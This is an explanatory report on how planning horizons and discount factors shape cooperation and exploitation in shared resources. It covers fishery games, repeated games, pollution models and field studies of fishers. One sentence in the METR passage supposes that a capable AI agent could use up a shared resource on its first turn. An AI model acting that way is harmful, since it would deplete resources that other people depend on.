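# Cooperation among learning agents with different planning horizons in shared resources

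## What it means to plan ahead when a resource is shared

A shared resource, or commons, is a stock or capacity that several agents draw on, where one agent's use reduces the amount or quality left for the others. Fisheries, pastures, forests and groundwater basins are standard examples, and a computer server that slows down as more people use it has the same structure. In 1968 the ecologist Garrett Hardin argued that users who each follow their own interest will ruin such a resource, an outcome he called the tragedy of the commons. The political economist Elinor Ostrom answered with evidence from communities that govern their own fishing grounds, forests and irrigation systems. Whether users ruin a commons or sustain it depends partly on their planning horizon, which is how far ahead an agent considers the consequences of its choices.

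*Evaluating Collective Behaviour of Hundreds of LLM Agents* (2026) includes a model of a renewable stock that is simple enough to work through by hand. Each round, a player who cooperates takes half of an equal share of the stock, and a player who defects takes the full share. If S′ units remain, the next round starts with S′ + 2S′(1 − S′/k) units, where k is the most the habitat can hold.

Suppose four players share a stock with a capacity of 100 units. If all four cooperate, each harvests 12.5, and the remaining 50 regrow to 100. If one player takes 25 instead, only 37.5 units remain, and the stock recovers to about 84. Even if everyone cooperates from then on, the stock takes several rounds to recover fully, and the group loses about 17.4 units of future harvest, more than the 12.5 extra units the over-user caught. A sole owner would bear that whole loss, but the over-user bears only a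 quarter of it, about 4.4 units, and ends up about 8 units ahead. If all four players follow the same reasoning in the same round, they take the whole stock and it never regrows.

This is a social dilemma, a situation in which each agent gains by defecting even though all do better if all cooperate. Cooperation here means taking less now than would maximise immediate reward, so that the resource lasts. The over-user's total of 8 units already includes every future harvest at full value, so patience alone does not remove the temptation to defect.

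### How a learning agent weighs the future

Many of the agents that researchers study in such settings start without the regrowth equation and have to learn from experience. In reinforcement learning, as Murphy (2024), in *Reinforcement Learning*, describes it, an agent observes its situation, chooses an action by a rule called a policy, receives a reward, and adjusts the policy so as to collect more reward over time. One common method, Q-learning, keeps an estimate Q(s, a) of how good action a is in state s. After each step the agent revises it:

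Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + α[r + γ max Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a)]

Here r is the reward just received, s′ is the new state, the maximum runs over the actions a′ available there, and α sets how far one experience moves the estimate. For an agent on a fishing ground, a large catch immediately raises the estimate for heavy fishing. The damage affects that estimate more slowly, because the agent must first reach a depleted ground and learn that catches there are poor, and later updates must then carry the low value back to the decision that caused the depletion. The factor γ controls how much the low value affects the estimate for that earlier decision.

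With several agents, the setting becomes a Markov game, in which the agents' joint actions determine both their rewards and the next state of the environment. In *Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning in Sequential Social Dilemmas*, Leibo, Zambaldi and colleagues (2017) define a Markov game by its states, the actions open to each player, a transition function that gives the probabilities of the next state, and a reward function for each player. Each player may see only part of the state. In a commons, the state includes the size of the stock. An ordinary repeated game, with the same payoffs every round, is the special case with a single state, so players' actions can affect later behaviour but not the later supply of the resource.

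The discount factor, written γ in the formula above and β or δ in other literatures, is a number between 0 and 1 that multiplies a reward's weight once for each step it lies in the future. The agent maximises r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ and so on. The effective horizon, 1/(1 − γ), is roughly the number of steps that carry weight, though later steps still carry some. *Simple Agent, Complex Environment* (2021) uses the same relation in reverse, setting γ = 1 − 1/τ for an agent meant to plan over τ steps. *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016) defines the horizon more strictly as the number of steps that hold all but a chosen fraction of the total weight. The last column below uses this definition with a fraction of 5%.

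| Discount factor | Effective horizon | Weight of a reward 10 steps ahead | Weight of a reward 100 steps ahead | Steps holding 95% of the weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2 | 0.001 | practically 0 | 5 |
| 0.9 | 10 | 0.35 | 0.00003 | 29 |
| 0.99 | 100 | 0.90 | 0.37 | 299 |

A step can be any length of time, so comparing discount factors across studies can mislead. A discount factor of 0.99 gives a planning horizon of about ten seconds for an agent that makes ten decisions a second, but a century for a fishery that sets its catch once a year. Murphy also interprets 1 − γ as the chance that the interaction ends at the next step. A fisher who expects to lose access to the fishing ground next season may therefore behave like one who cares little about next season.

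For the sole owner of the four-player stock, a single extra harvest of 12.5 units increases the total discounted return if the owner's discount factor is below about 0.85, an effective horizon of six or seven rounds, and reduces it above that. In other problems, an agent's choice can switch as its discount factor rises and then switch back. *Adaptive Multi-Horizon Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives a small example in which one branch of a fork yields rewards of 0, then 50, then −50. With a discount factor of γ, that branch is worth 50γ − 50γ², which is 4.5 at γ = 0.1, 12.5 at γ = 0.5 and 4.5 again at γ = 0.9. Very impatient and very patient agents both choose the other branch, but an agent in between chooses this one because it values the gain and gives too little weight to the later loss.

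### Three meanings of a long horizon

An agent can be called "farsighted" because it gives weight to future reward, knows how the resource responds to use, or considers how other agents will learn. It can do any of these without the others.

The discount factor measures how much weight an agent gives to future reward. It is part of the agent's goal, so learning more about the fish does not change it.

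A farsighted agent, as the term is used here, gives weight to distant rewards and considers how its use changes the resource. A myopic agent fails to do at least one of these. Agents have to rely on their beliefs about the resource because, as Murphy notes, an agent usually does not know the function by which its environment moves from one state to the next. A fisher with a discount factor of 0.99 values future catches highly, but has no reason to hold back if they believe that next year's stock will be 100 whatever happens this year. A marine biologist with a discount factor of 0.1 may predict exactly when the stock will collapse and still overfish, because they give little weight to future catches. Both are myopic.

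How far ahead an agent should plan also depends on how much it knows. *POMRL* (2022) shows that when an agent plans with a model estimated from data, the best discount factor for planning can be lower than the one used to evaluate its results, because errors in the model harm long plans more than short ones. The best horizon lengthens as data accumulate. An agent may therefore plan only a few steps ahead because it knows too little to plan further.

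A naive learner improves by trial and error and treats the other agents as a fixed part of its surroundings. Leibo and colleagues deliberately built their agents this way, so neither agent reasons about what the other is learning. Their default discount factor was 0.99, so the agents were patient as well as naive. A learning-aware agent takes into account how its actions change what the other agents learn, for instance that heavy fishing today may teach its neighbours that holding back does not benefit them.

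All three differ from the "time horizon" in news about AI progress. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, uses the phrase for the length of task, measured by how long a human expert would take, that it predicts an AI agent will complete with a given reliability, often 50%. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that evaluators estimate how long skilled people need for a set of mostly software tasks, run the AI agent on the same tasks, fit a curve of success against human time, and find where it crosses 50%. METR warns that the figure measures a task's difficulty, not how long an AI can act on its own. Its latest update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, November 2026), adds tasks that would take people far longer, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains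 Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). The measure doesn't include a discount factor, so an AI system that can finish a week of an engineer's work may still use up a shared resource on its first turn.

### Patience and the threat of retaliation

In the four-player example, the over-user came out ahead because the others kept cooperating. Usually they would react, and then the discount factor matters a great deal. The standard tool for studying this is the repeated prisoner's dilemma, in which two players each choose to cooperate or defect in every round. Both receive R if both cooperate and P if both defect. If only one defects, the defector receives T and the other receives S, with T > R > P > S.

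Suppose both players adopt permanent retaliation, which game theorists call grim trigger: cooperate until the other defects, then defect for ever. A player with discount factor δ who always cooperates collects R every round, worth R/(1 − δ) in total. A player who defects collects T once and P in every later round, worth T + δP/(1 − δ). Cooperation is at least as good when

R/(1 − δ) ≥ T + δP/(1 − δ).

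Multiplying by 1 − δ and collecting terms gives

δ ≥ (T − R)/(T − P).

The numerator is the one-time gain from defecting. The denominator is that gain plus R − P, the loss in each later round. For T = 5, R = 3 and P = 1, the threshold is 2/4, or 0.5, where cooperating and defecting are each worth exactly 6. If both players' discount factors are at least this high, the pair of strategies is an equilibrium, a set of strategies from which no agent gains by departing alone. This takes little patience, since an effective horizon of two rounds is enough. Maor and Solan (2014), in *Cooperation under Incomplete Information on the Discount Factors*, use a smaller temptation, T = 4, with the same R and P, which lowers the threshold to 1/3.

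Each player compares its own gain from defecting with its own discounted loss, so when discount factors differ, each must meet the threshold separately. Maor (2010) states this result for this strategy in his thesis, *Cooperation under Incomplete Information on the Discount Factors*. Suppose one player has a discount factor of 0.99, the other has 0.4, and S = 0. The impatient player values cooperation at 5 and immediate defection at about 5.7, so it defects. For the patient player, lasting cooperation would be worth 300, defecting from the start is worth 100, and cooperating once before retaliating is worth 99. The patient player therefore loses 200 because the agreement never forms, and only 1 more if it is exploited in the first round. Making the patient player more patient would not help, because the agreement holds only if the least patient player also meets the threshold. *Dynamics of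 Adversarial Attacks on Large Language Model-Based Search Engines* (2025) reaches the same conclusion in a different repeated game, both for permanent retaliation and for tit-for-tat, in which a player copies the other's last move.

Players often do not know how patient the others are. Maor and Solan show that a player who is patient enough to cooperate will still defect if it thinks the other is probably too impatient. How confident it must be in the other player depends on its own discount factor. With their payoffs (S is again 0), a player facing either a retaliator or a permanent defector should cooperate if the chance of a retaliator is at least (1 − δ)/(2δ). This threshold is 50% at δ = 0.5 but only about 6% at δ = 0.9, because the loss from one bad round is small compared with the gain from a long run of good ones. More patient agents are therefore more willing to cooperate with strangers,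 and they sometimes lose by doing so.

Retaliation is more destructive once the stock is included again. In the four-player example, if the other three respond to any over-harvest by taking full shares from the next round on, the over-user gets 25 units, then about 21 from the final harvest, then nothing. This is better for it than 12.5 units a round forever only if its discount factor is below about 0.68. Without retaliation, no discount factor would have deterred the first over-harvest. But the threat is to destroy the resource, so if one of the four players falls below 0.68 and the others carry out the threat, everyone loses the stock.

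The least-patient-player rule applies to this agreement, with its equal shares and permanent retaliation. Other agreements may survive where this one fails. Maor and Solan cite Ehud Lehrer and Ady Pauzner, who found in 1999 that players with different discount factors can typically reach combinations of payoffs that no mixture of single-round outcomes provides. They can do this by trading over time, with the impatient player taking more early and the patient player taking more later. Models of two users who share one fishery address the harder question of whether a living stock allows such a trade.

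### Two kinds of dominance

The claim that patient or impatient agents "win" in the long run can mean two things. They may have dominance in resources, which means holding or consuming most of the resource or wealth, or dominance in numbers, which means making up a growing share of the population under selection or imitation.

A strategy can do well by one of these measures and badly by the other. A few patient households that save for generations may end up owning nearly all the land in a district while remaining a small minority of its people. In the four-player stock, suppose that after each round everyone copies whoever harvested most. The other three players will copy the one who took 25 units, so over-use will spread to the whole population, but in the next round the four of them will exhaust the stock and have nothing left to own.

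No single field studies patience, knowledge of the resource and attention to other learners together, so the nine cases that follow come from several fields. They cover solved fishery games, measurements of real fishers, reinforcement learners, language-model agents, and models of wealth and selection. Few studies mix agents with different horizons in one group, so some of the evidence comes from groups whose members all share one horizon. That evidence is less useful for showing who exploits whom.

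## Two users of one fish stock with unequal patience

The smallest mixed group is one patient user and one impatient user who fish the same stock. Levhari and Mirman (1980) modelled two such users in *The Great Fish War*, in response to international disputes over fishing rights. The model has an exact solution, and economists have extended it many times. Both users know how the stock grows and how patient the other is, so neither has anything to learn, and any difference in their behaviour comes only from their discount factors. Alderborn and Marín-Solano (2025) note in *A Coalitional Great Fish War Model with Quasi-Hyperbolic Discounting* that the 1980 paper allowed unequal discount factors only where the users do not cooperate. This report covers that case first and agreements between unequal users later.

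### Solving the fishery

Let x be the stock at the start of a year, on a scale where an unfished stock settles at 1. The two users catch c₁ and c₂, and next year's stock is

(x − c₁ − c₂)^α,

where α lies between 0 and 1. With α = 0.5, a remainder of 0.25 grows to 0.5 by next year. A smaller α means faster regrowth, and at α = 1 the fish do not regrow at all. A catch of c is worth log c to the user, so doubling a small catch is worth as much as doubling a large one. User i's discount factor is β_i.

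Suppose that each user takes a fixed share of whatever stock there is. A stock that is 1% larger then gives user i a catch about 1% larger this year, α% larger next year, α²% larger the year after, and so on. With discounting, each unit of log stock is therefore worth

A_i = 1 + αβ_i + (αβ_i)² + … = 1/(1 − αβ_i).

Let S be what remains after both have fished. User i takes the other's catch as given and chooses c_i to maximise

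log c_i + αβ_i A_i log S.

A little more fishing raises the first term at the rate 1/c_i and lowers the second at the rate αβ_i A_i/S. At the best catch the two rates are equal, which gives

c_i = k_i S, with k_i = (1 − αβ_i)/(αβ_i).

The stock consists of the two catches and the remainder, so x = S(1 + k₁ + k₂), and user i's share of it is

k_i/(1 + k₁ + k₂).

Gråd's (2016) master's thesis, *Misreporting time preferences in the cooperative management of a common fish pool*, gives the same shares in a different notation. The impatient user always takes more because k_i falls as β_i rises, and the ratio between the two catches does not depend on the size of the stock.

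The condition c_i = k_i S means that each user takes the fraction 1 − αβ_i of what the other leaves. With α = 0.5, a patient user with β = 0.9 (an effective horizon of ten years) has k = 1.22 and takes 55% of what the other leaves. An impatient user with β = 0.5 (two years) has k = 3 and takes 75%.

### A prisoner's dilemma in patience

If the users keep to these shares, the stock settles at the level where regrowth replaces the catch. For α = 0.5, this steady stock equals the share of fish that the users leave in the water each year. The catches below are calculated from the formulas above and do not come from any of the papers.

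| Pair | Patient user's share | Impatient user's share | Share left | Patient user's steady catch | Impatient user's steady catch |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both patient | 35.5% each | – | 29.0% | 0.103 each | – |
| One of each | 23.4% | 57.4% | 19.1% | 0.045 | 0.110 |
| Both impatient | – | 42.9% each | 14.3% | – | 0.061 each |

Read as a choice between two ways of fishing, this is a prisoner's dilemma in patience. Against a patient neighbour, an impatient user lands 0.110 a year and a patient one 0.103. Against an impatient neighbour, the figures are 0.061 and 0.045. Impatience brings in more fish in both cases, yet two impatient users land far less than two patient ones. (Whether impatience would then spread through a population that copies success is a separate matter, taken up in "When selection favours the impatient".)

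The users maximise discounted log catches rather than steady catch, which is an outsider's measure, and the impatient user cares little where the stock ends up. When it shares an initially unfished stock with a patient user, its catches are 0.574, 0.251, 0.166 and 0.135 in the first four years, then approach 0.110. The first three years carry seven-eighths of the total weight in its objective. Neither user chooses its discount factor in this model.

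The dilemma remains under a fairer test, though. Suppose that a user whose real discount factor is 0.9 could commit to the impatient harvest rule, and that its neighbour knew this and adjusted. The user's discounted value can be expressed as the constant yearly catch that it would value equally. Starting from an unfished stock, the commitment raises this figure from 0.129 to 0.149 against a patient neighbour, and from 0.061 to 0.087 against one who fishes impatiently. Even a user that cares about the future therefore gains in both cases from being known to harvest impatiently, but if two patient users both made the commitment, each would get 0.087 instead of 0.129.

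That gain comes entirely from the neighbour taking less. When one user moves to the impatient rule, a patient neighbour cuts its share from 35.5% to 23.4% to protect what is left. If the neighbour kept taking 35.5%, only 7% of the fish would stay in the water and the promise would lower the user's value from 0.129 to 0.066. The promise must also be binding, because once the neighbour has cut its share to 23.4%, a user with β = 0.9 would rather take 42% of the stock than the promised 57%.

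The same response works in reverse when a user holds back. For every 100 fish that one user leaves, an impatient neighbour takes 75 and a patient one takes 55. Restraint still helps the stock, but the other user catches most of the spared fish. The split becomes more unequal if the patient member of the mixed pair is even more patient. With a discount factor of 0.99, its steady catch would fall from 0.045 to 0.040 and the impatient user's would rise from 0.110 to 0.119.

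Two competing users overfish even when both are patient. With β = 0.9, they together take 71% of the stock each year, while a single manager would take 55%. Under joint management with equal shares, each user would land about 0.124 a year instead of 0.103.

Alderborn and Marín-Solano list several limits of the model, including its assumption that fishing costs are the same for everyone. Log utility makes a catch of zero infinitely bad, so no user ever takes the last fish, and the stock always settles at some positive level. The model can rank degrees of depletion but can't produce a collapse. Because each user looks only at the current stock, nobody punishes past overfishing. Cave (1987), in *Long-Term Competition in a Dynamic Game*, added strategies that depend on past behaviour to the same fishery and gave conditions under which they support efficient harvesting, much like the retaliation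 threshold in the repeated prisoner's dilemma.

### When the choice of gear is final

Fishers can lower next year's catch, but they can't easily replace a trawler with a smaller boat. Joosten (2011), in *Social Dilemmas, Time Preferences and Technology Adoption in a Commons Problem*, studies two users who each choose a fishing technology once and keep it. One type of gear lets the stock recover fully. The second type reduces the stock but catches more than the first every year, whatever the other user does.

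In Joosten's main example, the stock stays full if both users choose the harmless gear, settles at half if one chooses the harmful gear, and falls to zero if both do. The long-run catches below are the full-stock catches multiplied by these levels.

| Choice of gear | Catch at full stock | Catch in the long run |
|---|---|---|
| Both harmless | 4 each | 4 each |
| One of each | 3.5 (harmless), 6 (harmful) | 1.75 (harmless), 3 (harmful) |
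| Both harmful | 5.5 each | 0 each |

A very impatient user looks only at the middle column, where harmful gear is better whatever the other user does. Two such users are content with the result, because each gets 5.5 now instead of the 4 they would get if both used harmless gear. A very patient user looks at the right-hand column, where harmless gear is always better. Joosten finds two further ranges between these extremes. Moderately impatient users are in a prisoner's dilemma, and both overfish. Moderately patient users are in a game of chicken. Each would like the other to hold back, and if neither randomizes, exactly one does in each stable outcome. The four cases differ only in how much weight the users give the future.

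Joosten then pairs users from different ranges, which gives six mixed pairs. In five of them, the more patient user chooses harmless gear and gets the second-worst result open to it, while the less patient user chooses harmful gear and gets its best. In the sixth, which pairs an impatient user with a very impatient one, both overfish and the stock falls to its minimum. The more patient user again gets its second-worst result, and the other gets its second-best.

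The patient user accepts this because it can still land 1.75 a year indefinitely, whereas if it also used harmful gear it would end up with nothing. Its neighbour knows this, so a threat to switch to harmful gear would not be credible. Each user also makes a single, irreversible choice of gear, which rules out any later punishment. In the five pairs where the patient user gives way, its restraint lets the stock survive at half its full size, mostly to the neighbour's benefit.

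These rankings compare each user's own outcomes, not the two users' wealth. They hold up fairly well within Joosten's framework. He repeats the analysis with hyperbolic discounting, under which weight falls quickly at first and slowly later, and gets the same set of games. The amount of patience that restraint requires does change, however. When overfishing shows up in the catch sooner, users prefer harmless gear at lower discount factors. When the lowest level to which the stock can fall is raised from zero to a tenth of full size, they need higher discount factors to prefer it, because the worst outcome is less severe. Joosten also places the discount rates reported for Irish Sea fishers, 25 to 40% a year, mostly in the range of the prisoner's dilemma.

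He can only ask whether patient users have lost out in a real case. In a dispute off Newfoundland, Canada settled for lower quotas than it had under an earlier agreement that Spanish boats had broken. That fits the pattern, but nobody measured how patient either side was, and the result could also be explained by Spain having a stronger bargaining position.

### One more country that plans ahead

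The users so far have differed in how much they value the future. In *The impact of foresight in a transboundary pollution game*, Benchekroun and Martín-Herrán study countries that value the future equally but differ in whether they take it into account when they act. The shared resource is a clean environment, and the stock that builds up is pollution.

A country that emits E gains AE − E²/2 from the production that causes those emissions, where A sets how valuable production is. It loses sP²/2 from the total stock of pollution P, where s sets how much damage pollution does. Emissions from all countries add to the stock, and a fixed fraction of it decays over time. Every country discounts future gains and losses at the same rate.

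A myopic country in this model does not regulate its industry, which emits A, the level at which one more unit adds nothing to current gains. In Benchekroun and Martín-Herrán's sense of myopia, the government may understand how pollution accumulates, but it lacks the law or the political will to regulate. A farsighted country sets its emissions with future damage in mind and emits less as the stock of pollution rises. When comparing outcomes, Benchekroun and Martín-Herrán count the damage for both kinds of country, so a country's welfare is measured the same way before and after it becomes farsighted.

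They prove that every country is better off when all are farsighted than when all are myopic, whatever the initial stock. At level A, the last units of emissions bring almost no gain, so a country loses almost nothing by making the first cuts, which spare everyone some damage. Each farsighted country still ignores the harm it does to the others, but its own share of the harm is enough to make it emit less than A.

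When one myopic country becomes farsighted in a group that already has some farsighted members, it cuts its emissions. The remaining myopic countries still emit A. The countries that were already farsighted now expect a cleaner future, so they emit more at any given level of pollution.

This response can outweigh the cut. Benchekroun and Martín-Herrán plot one case with two countries, A = 10, s = 0.1, and decay and discount rates of 0.1 each. Their formulas imply that while one country is myopic, it emits 10 and its farsighted neighbour emits nothing. When the myopic country acquires foresight, both emit about 5.5 at first, so total emissions rise from 10 to about 11. Once the pollution stock passes about 3.5, total emissions fall below 10, and the stock settles at 29 instead of 100. The country that changed course still gains a great deal in this case.

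A country can lose by acquiring foresight when more of its neighbours are farsighted. Benchekroun and Martín-Herrán simulated two to ten farsighted countries, considering only cases in which those countries never stop emitting entirely. They found that the loss occurs once the damage parameter s passes a threshold. For ten farsighted countries and one myopic one, with A = 1 and both rates at 0.1, the threshold from a clean start is about 0.006. The table applies their formulas to the same eleven countries at s = 0.05.

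| The eleventh country | Its own welfare | Welfare of each of the other ten | Long-run pollution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stays myopic | −21.5 | −25.7 | 11.7 |
| Becomes farsighted | −22.8 | −22.8 | 11.2 |

At the start, the eleventh country cuts its emissions from 1 to 0.57, but the other ten each add about 0.04, which together offsets 93% of the cut. The country's reduction of 0.43 therefore lowers world emissions by only 0.03. If all eleven were myopic, welfare would be about −1,003 each and pollution would climb to 110. The group therefore benefits enormously from foresight, even though its last myopic member has a reason to stay myopic.

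A country can do worse with a farsighted regulator than with none, even though the regulator could keep emissions at A, because the country loses the ability to commit. A country without a regulator will emit A whatever happens, and its neighbours cut back because they know this. A country with a regulator could announce the same plan, but its neighbours would expect it to respond to damage and would adjust accordingly. The patient fisher who bound itself to an impatient harvest rule also gained from being able to commit.

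The case where all the other countries are myopic supports this explanation. Benchekroun and Martín-Herrán find that a country then always gains from acquiring foresight, because the others don't respond to it. As the number of farsighted countries grows, the damage threshold above which a single myopic country loses by becoming farsighted falls. A lower discount rate also lowers this threshold. Greater patience among all the countries can therefore make foresight less attractive to the one that lacks it, because its neighbours cut their own emissions further to make up for its emissions.

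In all the simulations, the other countries gained when one more acquired foresight. In the example above, the ten gain about 2.8 each and the newcomer loses 1.3, so a small transfer from each of the ten would cover the newcomer's loss if welfare could be transferred like money. Benchekroun and Martín-Herrán also note that where the overall gain is close to zero, the newcomer loses in the early years and gains later. In that case, a loan might be enough.

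### Trading early catches for later ones

Unequal patience creates conflict over a stock, but it also allows a trade in which the impatient user catches more early and the patient user catches more later. *Repeated Games with Differential Time Preferences* (Lehrer and Pauzner, 1999) studies such trades in two-player games that repeat with the same payoffs each round.

Suppose that two users divide one unit every round and value payoffs in proportion to their size. An equal split gives each a discounted average of 0.5 per round. If instead a user with β = 0.5 takes everything for the first two rounds and a user with β = 0.9 takes everything afterwards, their discounted averages are 0.75 and 0.81. These add up to 1.56, more than the one unit available in any single round. Fujishige and Chen (2013) add that the set of possible bargains generally grows as the game gets longer, because payoffs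 can be shifted across more rounds.

The plan is weakest in the third round. By then the impatient user has had its share and will get nothing more from the agreement, so it would leave if it could secure even 0.1 a round without it. Lehrer and Pauzner show that this is a general problem, and that many trades that benefit both players when judged from the start cannot hold as equilibria, no matter how patient the players are. A smaller trade may hold. If the impatient user keeps 0.2 in each later round, the averages are 0.80 and 0.65, both still above an equal split, and it always has something to lose by leaving.

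People do find such trades. Agranov, Kim and Yariv (2024), in *Coordination with Differential Time Preferences*, had pairs of participants with different discount factors play repeated coordination games, in which players gain by settling on the same outcome but disagree about which. When the discount factors differed a lot, pairs commonly let the impatient player have the larger payoff first and the patient player have it later. Even a small difference reduced failures to coordinate, apparently because it made it obvious to both players who should go first. However, the experiment did not include a resource that could be depleted.

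A fish stock is more complicated because early catches reduce the breeding stock. In *A great fish war model with asymmetric players*, Breton and Keoula (2014) worked out cooperative harvests for the Levhari–Mirman fishery with unequal discount factors. An agreement gives the users weights w₁ and w₂ that add up to 1 and maximises the weighted sum of their values. User i then harvests a share w_i/(1 + B) of the stock, where B = w₁/k₁ + w₂/k₂. For the earlier mixed pair with α = 0.5, this formula gives the following calculated results.

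| Arrangement | Impatient user's share | Patient user's share | Share left | Impatient user's steady catch | Patient user's steady catch |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No agreement | 57.4% | 23.4% | 19.1% | 0.110 | 0.045 |
| Equal weights | 31.7% | 31.7% | 36.5% | 0.116 | 0.116 |
| Three to one for the impatient user | 51.6% | 17.2% | 31.3% | 0.161 | 0.054 |

Equal weights raise both users' steady catches, but the impatient user would refuse them because it would have to give up nearly half of this year's catch for slightly larger later catches, which it hardly values. At three to one in the impatient user's favor, both users also gain by their own discounted standards. The impatient user accepts only if its catch is at least about two and a half times the patient user's, and the patient user accepts only up to about 3.4 times. A deal can therefore help both users and leave more fish in the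 water, but only if the impatient user keeps most of the catch.

In this fishery, the gain from fixed shares doesn't depend on the size of the stock, so neither user would later prefer to return to open competition. Each could still gain by secretly taking more than its share, so the agreement needs a way to prevent that.

Agreements that shift shares over time are more fragile. In *Time Consistent Pareto Solutions in Common Access Resource Games with Asymmetric Players*, de-Paz, Marín-Solano and Navas (2011) consider two users of a stock that does not regrow, both with log utility. The plan that maximises the sum of their discounted utilities starts with equal extraction, but the impatient user's extraction then falls faster. With discount rates of 20% and 5% a year, the patient user would be extracting about 4.5 times as much as the other after ten years. Over a long enough horizon, the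 patient user would receive 80% of the resource.

The patient user may never receive that share. If the two renegotiate after ten years and maximise the same sum from that date, the plan is again to extract equally from then on. Users who can always renegotiate therefore extract equally at every moment, and each ends up with half. De-Paz and colleagues find equal extraction even when both users foresee the renegotiation and plan around it. The patient user's advantage depended on a promise about later years, so it disappears unless something binds the parties. Irrevocably dividing the stock at the start would bind them, which is the case of separately owned stocks.

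*International Fisheries Agreements* (2024) applies this to real treaties between countries, which may discount the future differently because their governing parties weigh conservation against economic activity differently, or because fish migrate through their waters on different routes. In the model, two countries with unequal time preferences begin by cooperating under a fixed sharing rule, as if the agreement would last forever. The paper reports that such a coalition always breaks down in finite time, whatever the sharing rule. It proposes dividing the joint gain by the dynamic Shapley value, which pays each country its contribution as that contribution changes over time and so removes the incentive to leave.

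When all countries choose their catches at the same time, coalitions of more than two are unstable in the standard fish war, because a member gains by leaving and taking advantage of the restraint of those who stay. This problem has little to do with unequal patience, and Breton and Keoula found that unequal discount rates do not solve it. Alderborn and Marín-Solano found that a strong bias towards the present, on top of ordinary discounting, sometimes makes a coalition of everyone stable. But they tested stability only in groups whose members share the same time preferences, so their result doesn't show who would exploit whom if those preferences differed.

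### Hiding one's patience

If an agreement gives more fish to whoever is less patient, users have a reason to seem less patient than they are. Gråd adds this incentive to the fishery model by having each country report a discount factor before the two bargain. They then choose the weights that maximise the product of their gains over open competition, a rule known as Nash bargaining. The thesis is purely theoretical and assumes that countries keep to the agreed quotas.

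Reporting less patience raises a country's weight in the agreement, because a country that cares little about the future seems to have less to gain from cooperation and needs a larger share to join. It also raises the total harvest, because the agreement now serves a country that appears to want its fish soon. The larger weight benefits the country, but the larger harvest hurts it if it is actually patient.

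In one of Gråd's examples, with α = 0.7, both countries have a true discount factor of 0.9 but can falsely report 0.8. If only one lies, it gains 1.64 in discounted utility and the honest one loses 2.17. If both lie, each loses 0.27 compared with honest reporting. Each country does better by lying whatever the other does, so they still face a prisoner's dilemma under the agreement that was meant to end it, and their lying lowers the fish stock. When the true factors are 0.99 and 0.8, the patient country gains by pretending to be impatient, at the expense of the country that really is impatient.

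Gråd also asks whether one country could induce the other to be honest by offering better terms. In the example, a country with a known discount factor of 0.99 manages a fish pool and offers terms to a newcomer whose factor is either 0.8 or 0.99. If the managing country's own weight is 1, it would have to offer an impatient newcomer a weight of 1.60 and a patient one only 0.72, so a patient newcomer would claim to be impatient. To make honesty equally attractive, it would have to offer 1.47 to a newcomer who admits to being patient.

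The concessions needed to keep a patient newcomer honest use up the managing country's whole gain from cooperating and leave it worse off than under open competition. In Gråd's figures, which are negative because they are logs of fractions, the managing country gets −301.2 if a patient newcomer deceives it, −292.5 if it makes those concessions, and −289.2 under competition. If the newcomer really is impatient, the agreement gives the managing country −301.2, much better than the −343.6 it would get under competition. The managing country should therefore offer these terms only if it thinks an impatient newcomer is likely enough.

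When the stock grows slowly, a patient newcomer does better by reporting its discount factor truthfully. At α = 0.9, it gets −607.6 by telling the truth and −1,051.3 by lying. The false report would lead both countries to fish hard from a stock that takes a long time to recover, and a country whose true discount factor is 0.99 discounts that loss very little.

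## Fishers whose patience has been measured

In the fishery models, each user knows the other's discount factor and the impatient one takes more. To test that prediction on real fishers, researchers first measure patience, usually by offering a choice between a smaller payment soon and a larger one later. They then compare each fisher's choices with how that fisher uses the fishing ground. Fishers who share a ground differ in patience, so this evidence comes from mixed groups, although the researchers did not form the groups themselves.

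### Patience and the mesh of a net

Fehr and Leibbrandt (2011), in *A field study on cooperativeness and impatience*, studied fishermen whose main, and often only, income came from open-access fishing grounds. The fishermen took part in an experiment that measured their patience and in a public goods game, in which each player decides how much money to keep and how much to give to a fund that benefits the whole group.

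Fehr and Leibbrandt compared the results with the mesh size of the fishermen's nets. A net with small holes catches young fish that have not yet bred, which lowers later catches for everyone, including the net's owner. Fishermen who were more patient, and those who were more cooperative, exploited the grounds less in their daily work. A patient fisherman may hold back to protect his own later catches, and a cooperative one for his neighbours' sake.

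*Cooperativeness and Impatience in the Tragedy of the Commons* (2008), the working version of the paper, also reports whether patience predicted giving in the public goods game. It did not, as expected, because what a player keeps in that game has no effect on any future stock. If the patience test had measured general good nature instead, patient fishermen would probably have given more. The check is less useful for ruling out poverty as an explanation, because a fisherman who is short of money might take the early payment and use a fine net, yet give as much as anyone else in a game.

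Evidence from Ghana is similar. In work summarised by UNU-WIDER, a research institute of the United Nations University, impatient fishers broke the law on minimum net mesh size more heavily, judging by the quantity of juvenile fish they caught.

But impatient fishers may break rules for reasons unrelated to the stock. Akpalu (2008), in *Fishing regulations, individual discount rate, and fisherman behaviour*, models a fisher who earns extra income from an offence until the authorities catch and punish them. Because the punishment lies in the future, an impatient fisher gives it less weight, even if they never think about next year's fish. In a study of illegal lights that attract fish, Akpalu (2011) found that discount rates, social pressure and the severity of punishment influenced both whether fishers broke the rule and how much they invested in the equipment. Data on illegal fishing therefore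 reflect both concern for the stock and fear of punishment.

Torres-Guevara and Schlüter (2016), in *External validity of artefactual field experiments*, ran a public goods game and two patience experiments with fishermen from Tasajera, a small community on Colombia's Caribbean coast. Neither the men's patience nor their giving in the game had a robust correlation with several indices of the ecological impact of their fishing. Torres-Guevara and Schlüter suggest that local circumstances and the way researchers measure real-life cooperation may explain why the experiments and daily behaviour differed.

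### The opposite result in Zanzibar

In *Time Preferences and Natural Resource Extraction Behavior*, Javaid, Kulesz and colleagues (2016) expected impatient fishers to take more. They recruited 240 fishers from ten villages in Zanzibar, almost all of whom lived mainly from fishing. They excluded those who made inconsistent choices in the patience test, which left 188 for the main analysis.

Each fisher made ten choices, split between two lists, between a smaller payment and a larger one two weeks later. In one list the smaller payment came the same day, and in the other it came the next day. The researchers then paid out one of the ten choices at random, and participants received a receipt with the researchers' contact details. The sample's average discount factor was 0.63. A fisher with that discount factor values 630 shillings today as much as 1,000 in two weeks. About a fifth of the fishers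 were present-biased, meaning they discounted more heavily when the smaller payment was available that day than when both payments came a day later.

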